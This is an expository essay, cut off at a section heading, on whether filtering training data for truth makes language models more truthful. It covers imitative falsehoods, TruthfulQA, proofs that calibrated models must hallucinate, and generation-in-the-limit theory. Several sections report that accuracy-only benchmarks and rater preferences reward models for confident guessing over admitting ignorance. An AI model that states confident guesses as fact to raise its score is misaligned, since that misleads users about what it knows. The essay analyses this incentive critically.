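# Selecting training data for truthfulness, and the cost in fluency and coverage

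## What is being asked, and the argument that models learn what their data rewards

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To produce an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

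Developers build such a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, an algorithm runs through a huge corpus, much of it web pages, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its corpus. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or answers. Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely.

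Web pages contain a good deal that is false. If a model continues text the way its corpus does, the obvious remedy is to give it only true text. The question is whether that would work, and at what price. Two quantities matter throughout. The truth rate is the share of statements about a given matter in the training data that are true. Coverage is the range of subjects and facts that a corpus contains or a model can answer about. A developer who deletes everything unverified raises the truth rate and probably cuts coverage, and fluency, the ability to produce natural and detailed text on request, may suffer too. (Someone also has to decide what counts as true, a problem for the later discussion of companies and laws.)

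### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Three properties that a model can have separately are easily confused. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines the first two. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A model that represents as fact the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and repeats it, is honest but untruthful.

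Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because statements can be checked against the world, whereas there is no agreed way to determine what a model believes. They also point out that a developer who benefits from a falsehood could train a system to believe it, and the system would then be honest in stating it. They acknowledge that a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful by their definition. Any claim that a method makes models more truthful therefore needs a second figure for how much the models still tell people.

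A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Likewise, a model is calibrated if 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. A calibrated model can often be wrong, provided its probabilities are correspondingly low.

### What the loss rewards

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it for whole texts as

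L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a text drawn from the training distribution, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to it, and E stands for the average. Token by token, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 on the token that comes next costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

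The argument that models repeat the falsehoods in their data is short:

1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.
2. The text contains false statements, some of them common.
3. So the best-scoring model gives those false statements the probability that their frequency warrants, and will sometimes produce them.

Suppose a question occurs 100 times in a corpus, always in the same words. The true answer follows it 80 times, and the same false answer follows it the other 20. Let q be the probability the model assigns to the true answer, with 1 − q on the false one. The average loss is then −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). It is lowest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8.

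| Probability of the true answer | Probability of the false answer | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The model in the last row is the most truthful of the four and has the worst score. Each of the 20 false answers adds 4.61 nats to its loss, which far outweighs the reduction on the 80 true ones, and further training would push it back towards 0.8. If the 20 false answers in the corpus were corrected, the loss at 0.99 would be only 0.01 nats per answer, and it would keep falling as q approached 1. The same training method would then push the model towards truth, which is the argument for selecting data.

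Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of the first step. They consider multiplying the probability of every text above some threshold probability by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. If the model gives these texts too much or too little probability overall, some factor other than 1 will lower the loss, so training has not finished. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up calibrated, at least in this weak sense. Their proof assumes error-free training data. The 80/20 corpus contains errors, so the model ends up matched to the text rather than to the truth, giving 0.8 to a true answer and 0.2 to a false one.

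The model's error rate then depends on how the program chooses answers. It gives the false answer 20% of the time if it samples in proportion to the probabilities, and never if it always picks the most likely answer. Developers can move between these two methods with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 lowers the error rate in the example to about 6%. As T approaches 0, the error rate also approaches zero.

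Lowering the temperature favors whichever answer is most common in the corpus, so it improves accuracy only when that answer is true. Suppose the true answer follows a question 40 times and a false one follows it 60 times. A model that matches these frequencies gives the false answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time if it always picks the likeliest answer.

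The example leaves out context. A real model's probabilities depend on all the text before the question, so the same question may get different answers in a medical textbook and on a home-remedy forum. Strictly, the argument predicts falsehoods only in contexts where people write them.

### The argument in 2021

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) ran the first large test of this argument in *TruthfulQA*. They coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution, and distinguished it from an error caused by lack of ability. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's model GPT-3 gave 14812 (the product is 152,643). It made this error because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because its training text had taught it that answer, so a larger model should do better. But a larger model should produce more imitative falsehoods, because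 it is better at imitating its training text.

Their benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Two examples are whether cracking your knuckles causes trouble and what happens if you smash a mirror. They wrote a first batch, tested it on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they added 380 more without testing them. They then had the models answer at temperature zero. In terms of the worked example, they looked for questions where the falsehood might be the most likely answer, and then took the most likely answer. The scores are good evidence that imitative falsehoods exist, but they don't measure how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

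The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The effect of model size drew attention. With the standard prompt, GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 37% at 350 million parameters to 20% at 175 billion. On the mirror question, the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

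That pair of answers also shows a weakness in the comparison, because the test counts "No comment" and true but irrelevant statements as truthful. When only answers that are both true and informative are counted, the smallest GPT-3 scored 14% and the largest 18%, so the small model's whole lead came from true but uninformative answers. Still, the largest model stated more falsehoods, and Lin and colleagues had further evidence that imitation was the cause. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, larger models did better. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models not used to choose the questions, showed the same decline, with its largest member about 17 points less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

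*Truthful AI*, from the same year and also co-written by Owain Evans, argues more generally that imitation makes a system "somewhat truthful by default", since much of what people write is true. The paper cites GPT-3's 44% accuracy across a wide range of standardised tests, which was well above chance, and notes that the model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy. But a model also reproduces common misconceptions because it is good at imitation, and a larger model will be better at it still. Evans and colleagues call this argument speculative, which is fair, as they had only one generation of models to examine.

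They add a point that the 80/20 example misses, which is that people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know. A model that imitates them learns to profess ignorance about what the writers didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know. So even perfectly sincere text is poor training data for abstention (declining to answer).

Evans and colleagues propose, among other remedies, changing the training data. They would give more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts and less to unreliable pages, mark texts with judgements of their truth, and add material such as maps, sensor readings and databases that statements can be checked against. They warn that changing the data costs more than changing the prompt or fine-tuning on a small set of examples.

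### What became of the finding about size

The decline in truthfulness with model size did not hold as a general rule. A later appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports newer models whose scores rose again at the largest sizes. The training of each went beyond plain imitation of web text. For example, OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's pretraining data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to answer as if it had been given a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers, and without that step the model's scores still fell with size. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the benchmark's highest scorers were often the most capable models available.

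There is some doubt about what the later scores measure. The multiple-choice version of the test had a flaw that could inflate scores, so Evans, Chua and Lin's post replaced it with a choice between two answers. The two-answer version also has a flaw. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that helps tell that version's true answers from its false ones without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

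The most systematic study of model size, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, as small models grew, their scores rose on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and fell on TruthfulQA. Past a certain size, both scores rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and families trained on curated data, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no dip in TruthfulQA scores. This supports data selection only weakly, because the study uses an older multiple-choice format and compares families that differ in more than their data. Amin concedes that in the clearest before-and-after case, two generations of the Qwen models, the effect of curation cannot be separated from that of other changes to the training.

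The core of the argument does not depend on model size. In the 80/20 example, a larger model gets closer to 0.8 and then stops, so it does not keep getting worse. Models whose developers changed the data or added fine-tuning are not counterexamples, because the argument concerns imitation of unselected text. Amin's larger web-trained base models are harder to reconcile with it, as they seem to improve by imitation alone. Perhaps larger models are better at distinguishing contexts that call for a factual answer from those that call for folklore, which would fit the strict form of the argument, but this is a conjecture.

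### Three sources of false output

Repeating falsehoods is only one way a model comes to state them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces hallucinations, meaning plausible and confident falsehoods, to other causes as well. Three sources of falsehoods matter when choosing training data, and selection affects each differently.

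According to the argument above, the problem comes from falsehoods in the data. Removing or correcting them addresses it directly, but only to the extent that people can find them.

A model can also give false answers because a fact is missing from its data. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those dates need not have come from any web page. A model that has learned what birthdays look like can produce a date without having learned this particular birthday. Deleting false pages does not prevent such errors, and deleting unverified pages may make them more common, since some of those pages will hold the only record of a fact.

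The remaining source is training that rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth zero. Developers choose between models on such scores. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. Human raters can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident,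 fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. Choosing a cleaner pretraining corpus doesn't change these incentives, but choosing the answers used in fine-tuning might.

Some errors, such as the failed multiplication, fall outside all three. In that case the model is not capable enough for the task, and checking its training data for falsehoods would not fix the error.

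### The reply that errors scatter

The best objection to the imitation argument is that a model can match its text and still be more accurate than its sources, because a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If a thousand writers make independent mistakes about where a battle took place, they name hundreds of different towns, while the writers who are right all name the same one. The true answer can then be the most likely single answer even if most of the writers are wrong.

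*Transcendence* (2024) proves the simplest case, in which a source gives a correct answer some of the time and otherwise picks at random from all possible outputs. The random picks spread evenly, so a correct answer is always more likely than any given error, however noisy the source. A model that has learned this distribution will therefore be correct more often than its source once the temperature is low enough.

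Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small but real language model in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a large network of facts about fictional entities, so that the model couldn't already know any of them, and simulated "experts" who each knew a set fraction of the facts. Where an expert didn't know a fact, the researchers replaced the correct entity with a random wrong one of the same type, such as one country for another. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on ten million short paragraphs written in the experts' names. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model's most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When its answers were sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

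This result seriously challenges the assumption that a truth rate of 20% must mean a model that is 20% accurate, but it depends on how many different wrong answers the data contains. If 80% of statements are wrong and the errors spread evenly over m alternatives, each error has a share of 0.8/m, so the truth leads only when m is greater than 4. A question about a person's employer has far more than four possible wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, has only one, so all the errors fall on it.

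People also tend to make the same errors even when many different ones are possible. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is not a reliable guide to the truth. They offer a second route to accuracy, in which people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, their answers dominate there, whatever everyone else believes. The paper's simulations support this when experts keep closely enough to their subjects. How far the web meets that condition surely varies by topic, and it seems unlikely to hold for health advice.

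So the imitation argument and the reply to it apply to different falsehoods. Slips, typing errors and private confusions mostly cancel out, so a developer may gain little by removing them. The belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck does not cancel out, because everyone who believes it makes the same error. Krestnikov (2026) tested this contrast directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on scattered and on consistent errors.

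## Why a corpus without errors still yields invented facts

Even if a developer removed every false statement from a corpus, both isolated errors and common myths, a model trained on the rest would still produce some falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated model invents certain kinds of fact at about the rate at which such facts appear only once in its training data.

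The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, at a named place and for a stated reason. Nothing else in a corpus would show whether that is true. They contrast arbitrary facts with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right from a rule even if nobody has written them down.

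A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will invent facts, such as a lunch that nobody ate.

### Counting the facts seen once

How many lunches the model invents depends on how much of what people write is missing from the corpus. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this missing share, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of observations in the corpus that occur exactly once.

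Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about a person whose birthday is stated nowhere else in it. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources is almost equivalent to the removed one, except that it is compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999. So about 20% of new birthday statements will give a birthday that the corpus lacks.

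Kalai and Vempala call this estimate the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, including repeats. If the other 800 statements state 100 famous birthdays eight times each, two thirds of the 300 distinct birthdays appear only once, but the monofact rate is still 20%.

If 20% of the birthday statements that people write are absent from the corpus, a calibrated model also gives about 20% of its probability to statements that are absent from the corpus. Nothing in its training distinguishes the true ones, so for a person whose birthday is missing, the model can only spread its probability over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, although every statement in the corpus was true.

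Kalai and Vempala state the result as a lower bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to pieces of information and how often that information appears in text from the same sources. The proof assumes that documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that these facts are true. It also assumes that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

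The third term is negligible for lunches because the possible combinations of people, foods, places and days vastly outnumber the real ones. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which more than cancels a monofact rate of 20%. The reasoning about birthdays is sound, but the 2024 bound is too loose to prove it, and a later theorem was needed.

Kalai and Vempala also show that, in general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher. They describe a program that memorises the facts in the corpus and outputs randomly chosen unseen statements at a rate equal to the monofact rate. That program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

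The bound gives different predictions for different kinds of fact. If half of all lunch reports occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. Authors and publishers repeat the titles of books and articles on web pages and in CVs and indexes, so the monofact rate for titles should be low. The bound therefore doesn't explain the made-up references for which language models became notorious. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity causes them, and think that changes to pretraining might fix the problem.

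### Generating is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues derived a more general result in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid text with that of classifying text as valid or not, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model's probabilities can be used for both tasks, and they proved that a model that classifies text badly must also make errors when it generates.

The bound has these ingredients:

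- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the distribution of the training text. It contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model's distribution, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that a text it generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the Is-It-Valid test. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
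- T is the set of texts above that threshold, and δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. This is the weak form of miscalibration that minimising the loss pushes towards zero.

Then, for any model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof has two parts, one for each kind of misclassification. Each error that the model classifies as valid has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The valid texts that the model classifies as errors make up a share m of the training distribution, and so m/2 of the test. The model must give texts below the threshold a total probability within δ of m. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least m − |V|/|E| − δ, falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

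If a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, a model can judge whether a proposed date is correct no better than chance, so its error rate on that task, err_iiv, is 1/2. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If such questions in the corpus are always answered with a date, the model's error rate when it generates an answer is at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% minus the miscalibration δ.

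To get from one person to a whole corpus, Kalai and colleagues use a neat device. Training cannot depend on birthdays that the corpus lacks, so the proof may treat those birthdays as drawn at random after training has finished. The resulting bound for birthdays is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

again for at least 99% of cases. N is the number of training examples, and sr is the monofact rate without counting abstentions. With a billion examples and a monofact rate of 20%, the floor is just under 19%, less δ. With 10,000 examples the third term alone exceeds 90 percentage points, so the guarantee has force only for large corpora.

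This floor is an average over questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts for far more than a local councillor's. Chatbot users may well ask about obscure matters more often than the web mentions them, in which case the error rate would be higher. This also limits the benefit of keeping only facts that several sources confirm. Such filtering lowers the corpus's monofact rate, and the floor with it, but the new floor is an average over questions in the proportions of the smaller corpus, which leaves out the deleted facts that users can still ask about.

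Kalai and colleagues assume a corpus without errors because a floor on the rate of invented facts that holds under ideal conditions should hold all the more with realistic data. They also allow the corpus to contain any number of honest admissions of ignorance, and they explicitly reject the idea that removing errors and adding such admissions would solve most of the problem. A calibrated model would say "I don't know" only as often as the corpus's writers did, a difficulty that Evans and colleagues raised in 2021.

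Spelling and grammar follow rules that are easy to check, so err_iiv is low and the bound permits a model with few such errors. But the model must be able to represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from only the two before it. It cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" is too far back. On those two sentences it errs at least half the time, however clean its data. Counting letters is a modern example. Asked ten times for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right.

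### Two models that never err

A model that only recites documents from an error-free corpus makes no errors. Neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything. The bound holds for both, but through δ. Take again a corpus with a monofact rate of 20%, and suppose it contains no abstentions:

| Model | False statements | Miscalibration (δ) | Loss on true statements outside the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
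| Spreads 20% of its probability over unseen statements | about 20% | about 0 | finite |
| Recites the corpus | none | about 0.2 | infinite |
| Always answers "I don't know" | none | 1 | infinite |

The reciting model puts all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of what its sources would write, which gives a δ of 0.2 and exactly cancels the floor. The last column follows from the loss formula. Both error-free models assign zero probability to true statements they have not seen, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so their loss is infinite and pretraining pushes a model away from both. Kalai and colleagues say only that such models fail at density estimation, the task of matching the distribution of text.

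Fluency and truth conflict only in this narrow, formal sense. The theorem gives no reason to expect worse grammar from a truthful model, which can say "I don't know" in perfect English. Falsehoods arise when a model supplies specific details as readily as people do, without the knowledge those people had when they wrote.

The theorems also don't show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that wouldn't hallucinate, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Later training can move a model away from calibration, and apparently does. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards,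 although calibration on a four-option test isn't quite the property used in the theorems.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers could avoid the bound by training base models to abstain whenever they lack a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of models discourages this, since a guess can earn a point and an abstention cannot. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

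The full SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show how much depends on the scoring. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the usual scoring came from declining to answer when unsure, not from a lack of knowledge.

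Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern, so anyone judging by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If the penalty is L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With the penalty stated, the remedy improved all four models' scores. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

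The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that such scores caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues concede in a summary for OpenAI's website that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers use benchmark scores to choose training data as well as algorithms, so a corpus that taught a model to abstain at the right moments could easily be rejected in favour of one that taught it to guess.

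### Repeating facts on purpose

Abstention is one way to give up calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested whether hallucination follows the monofact rate, then tried another way to give up calibration.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before. The training data consisted of 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To set the monofact rate, they drew the number of copies of each record from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce corpora ranging from highly repetitive ones to ones where almost every record appeared once. They had each model generate 10,000 records and counted those that matched no real film.

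As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound only because miscalibration also rose. At a monofact rate of 100%, with half the output true, the model must be miscalibrated by nearly 50 percentage points. The monofact rate alone would have overestimated the errors by a factor of two. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the type of model and the data, and they treat the bound as a guide to the direction in which errors change, which seems right.

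The next experiment kept the monofact rate fixed and deliberately worsened the model's calibration. In a bigram model trained on 5,000 records, counting 312 of them twice cut hallucination by half in some cases. The benefit came from weighting some records more than others, since counting every record twice left the probabilities unchanged and had no effect.

Miao and Kearns ran the same test on four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, which they fine-tuned on invented biographies containing details such as a person's birth date, home town and employer. Without deliberate repetition, the models learned faster and hallucinated less when the monofact rate was low. Then, late in the training of T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, and hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact barely changed, while a model trained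 without the repetition kept improving slowly.

They report a significant reduction in 6 of 8 configurations, which differed in how many examples they repeated and how often. The significance test in the main text compares miscalibration before and after, not hallucination itself. In both GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Combining the two did not reduce hallucination in any model. Since chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, the 40% figure is a poor guide to what a developer could expect today.

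Miao and Kearns attribute the gain to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated examples, so that it draws less often from the uncertain region where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. But they measured hallucination as the share of false statements in freely generated text, and a model can lower that share by reciting the same few biographies. They acknowledge that a model may become prone to bring up whatever it saw repeated. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a narrower range of output, which can't be detected from their error rates alone.

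Miao and Kearns's results count against the common practice of deleting duplicates from training data. Developers have good reason to delete them, though, because repetition encourages a model to memorise instead of learning rules. Miao and Kearns leave open whether their method would harm skills such as arithmetic.

### Which departures from calibration help

In the bound, miscalibration only lowers the floor. It need not lower the number of errors, as the GPT-2 models showed. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify what has to change. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability that it gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data is entirely true, every false statement is outside it, so a model cannot hallucinate without innovating. They prove that the converse almost always holds too, under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen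 statements are equally likely to be true:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|)),

with a probability of at least 1 − ε. K is the largest number of true statements there can be, and |U| is the number of statements absent from the corpus. If K is a millionth of |U| and ε is 1%, then at least 99.99% of what the model adds to its corpus is false.

Giving up calibration therefore reduces invented facts only if the model generates statements from outside its training corpus less often. The T5 result is consistent with this, since repetition shifts probability onto statements already in the corpus. Abstention is also consistent with it, provided "I don't know" counts as a statement in the corpus.

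The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound had an error term that grew with the number of documents, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate. More text can still help indirectly, because fewer facts are missing and a calibrated model is less likely to go beyond its corpus.

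The assumption about unseen statements limits the result to arbitrary facts. A model that has learned to add can state sums that nobody has written down, and they will be true. Das and Srivastava's experiment does little to show how far the result extends. They trained simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked "hallucination", but they counted a text as a hallucination if human or AI judges thought it could not be a review. This test measures plausibility, so it would miss a false review that sounded plausible.

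A model can therefore eliminate hallucinations about arbitrary facts only by never going beyond its corpus. A different branch of theory, known as generation in the limit, studies how much range a model must give up when some unseen statements do follow a pattern.

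## The proved trade-off between accuracy and breadth

When facts follow a pattern, a model that has found the right pattern can make true statements that are not in its corpus. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat this task as a game between a learner, which is a program, and an opponent. Both are given the same possibly infinite list of "languages". A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as sentences or numbers. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of each language as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true in that world.

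The opponent secretly picks one language from the list as the target and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string that it has not yet seen. Nobody tells it whether that string is valid, meaning that it belongs to the target. The learner wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and it need not know when it has made the last one. Since the opponent shows only valid strings, the training data contains no errors.

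In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version, in which the learner must name the target, and proved it impossible even for some simple lists. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it, and few do. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new valid strings is possible for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### Validity through narrow output

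Suppose the list contains three languages: the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. The opponent has shown 8, 16 and 24, which belong to all three languages. The table compares two ways for the learner to continue.

| Target | Multiples of 8: share valid | Multiples of 8: share of target covered | Multiples of 2: share valid | Multiples of 2: share of target covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
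| Multiples of 8 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Multiples of 2 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Multiples of 8 are always safe because they belong to every language that fits the examples. But if the target is the even numbers, the cautious learner leaves out three quarters of them. The loss is temporary in this case because the opponent must eventually show the number 2, and the learner can then widen its output.

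On longer lists there may be no safe strings at all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a list in which each language is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus a finite set of other numbers. However many numbers the opponent has shown, they might all come from the finite set, so the learner has to risk guessing a number outside the target language. Trying the languages in order until one fails does not work, because the learner may reach a language that contains the whole target and more, which no valid example will ever contradict.

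The learner keeps moving towards smaller languages. At step t, it looks at the first t languages and discards any that lack a string the opponent has shown. It then keeps each remaining language that is contained in all the remaining ones before it. The kept languages form a nested chain, and the learner outputs an unseen string from the smallest.

If a language comes before the target on the list and lacks one of the target's strings, the learner discards it once the opponent shows that string. After finitely many steps, every surviving language before the target contains the whole target, so the target joins the chain permanently. Every language further down the chain lies inside the target, so the learner can safely generate from it. But the learner never identifies which language in the chain is the target, so it may have to keep descending, and its output may come from an ever smaller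 part of the target.

Such a learner can win the game and still be useless. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as successfully generating English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every winning method must give up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings.

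### Why full breadth is impossible

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this for a large class of models. They replaced the opponent with random draws from a fixed probability distribution that covers the target. Let K be the target, S the training examples and supp(G) the set of strings that the trained model G can output. Their two requirements are:

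- Consistency: the probability that supp(G) ⊆ K \ S approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, so the model outputs only unseen valid strings.
- Breadth: the probability that supp(G) ⊇ K \ S approaches 1, so the model can output every unseen valid string.

No learner in this class can meet both requirements on any list for which Gold's naming task is impossible. The proof requires a program that can determine whether the model can output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a program exists for any model that generates text token by token, including one that calls on other software. If such a model's possible outputs matched the target exactly, a program could name the target by comparing those outputs with the languages on the list, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out.

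*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a list on which every program fails without that condition. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from −i upwards. The opponent begins with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the target is "0 and up", the learner must at some point stop producing negative numbers. Once it has, the opponent shows −1 and continues counting upwards until the learner has restricted itself to "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never restricts itself at some stage, the opponent stays at that stage and the learner's errors never end. If the learner restricts itself at every stage, the opponent ends up showing every integer, so the target is the set of all integers. The learner has then restricted itself infinitely often to a range that leaves out infinitely many of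 them.

Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a slightly weaker requirement, which lets the model miss any finite number of valid strings. They found that models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing cannot meet this requirement either.

### What labelled falsehoods add

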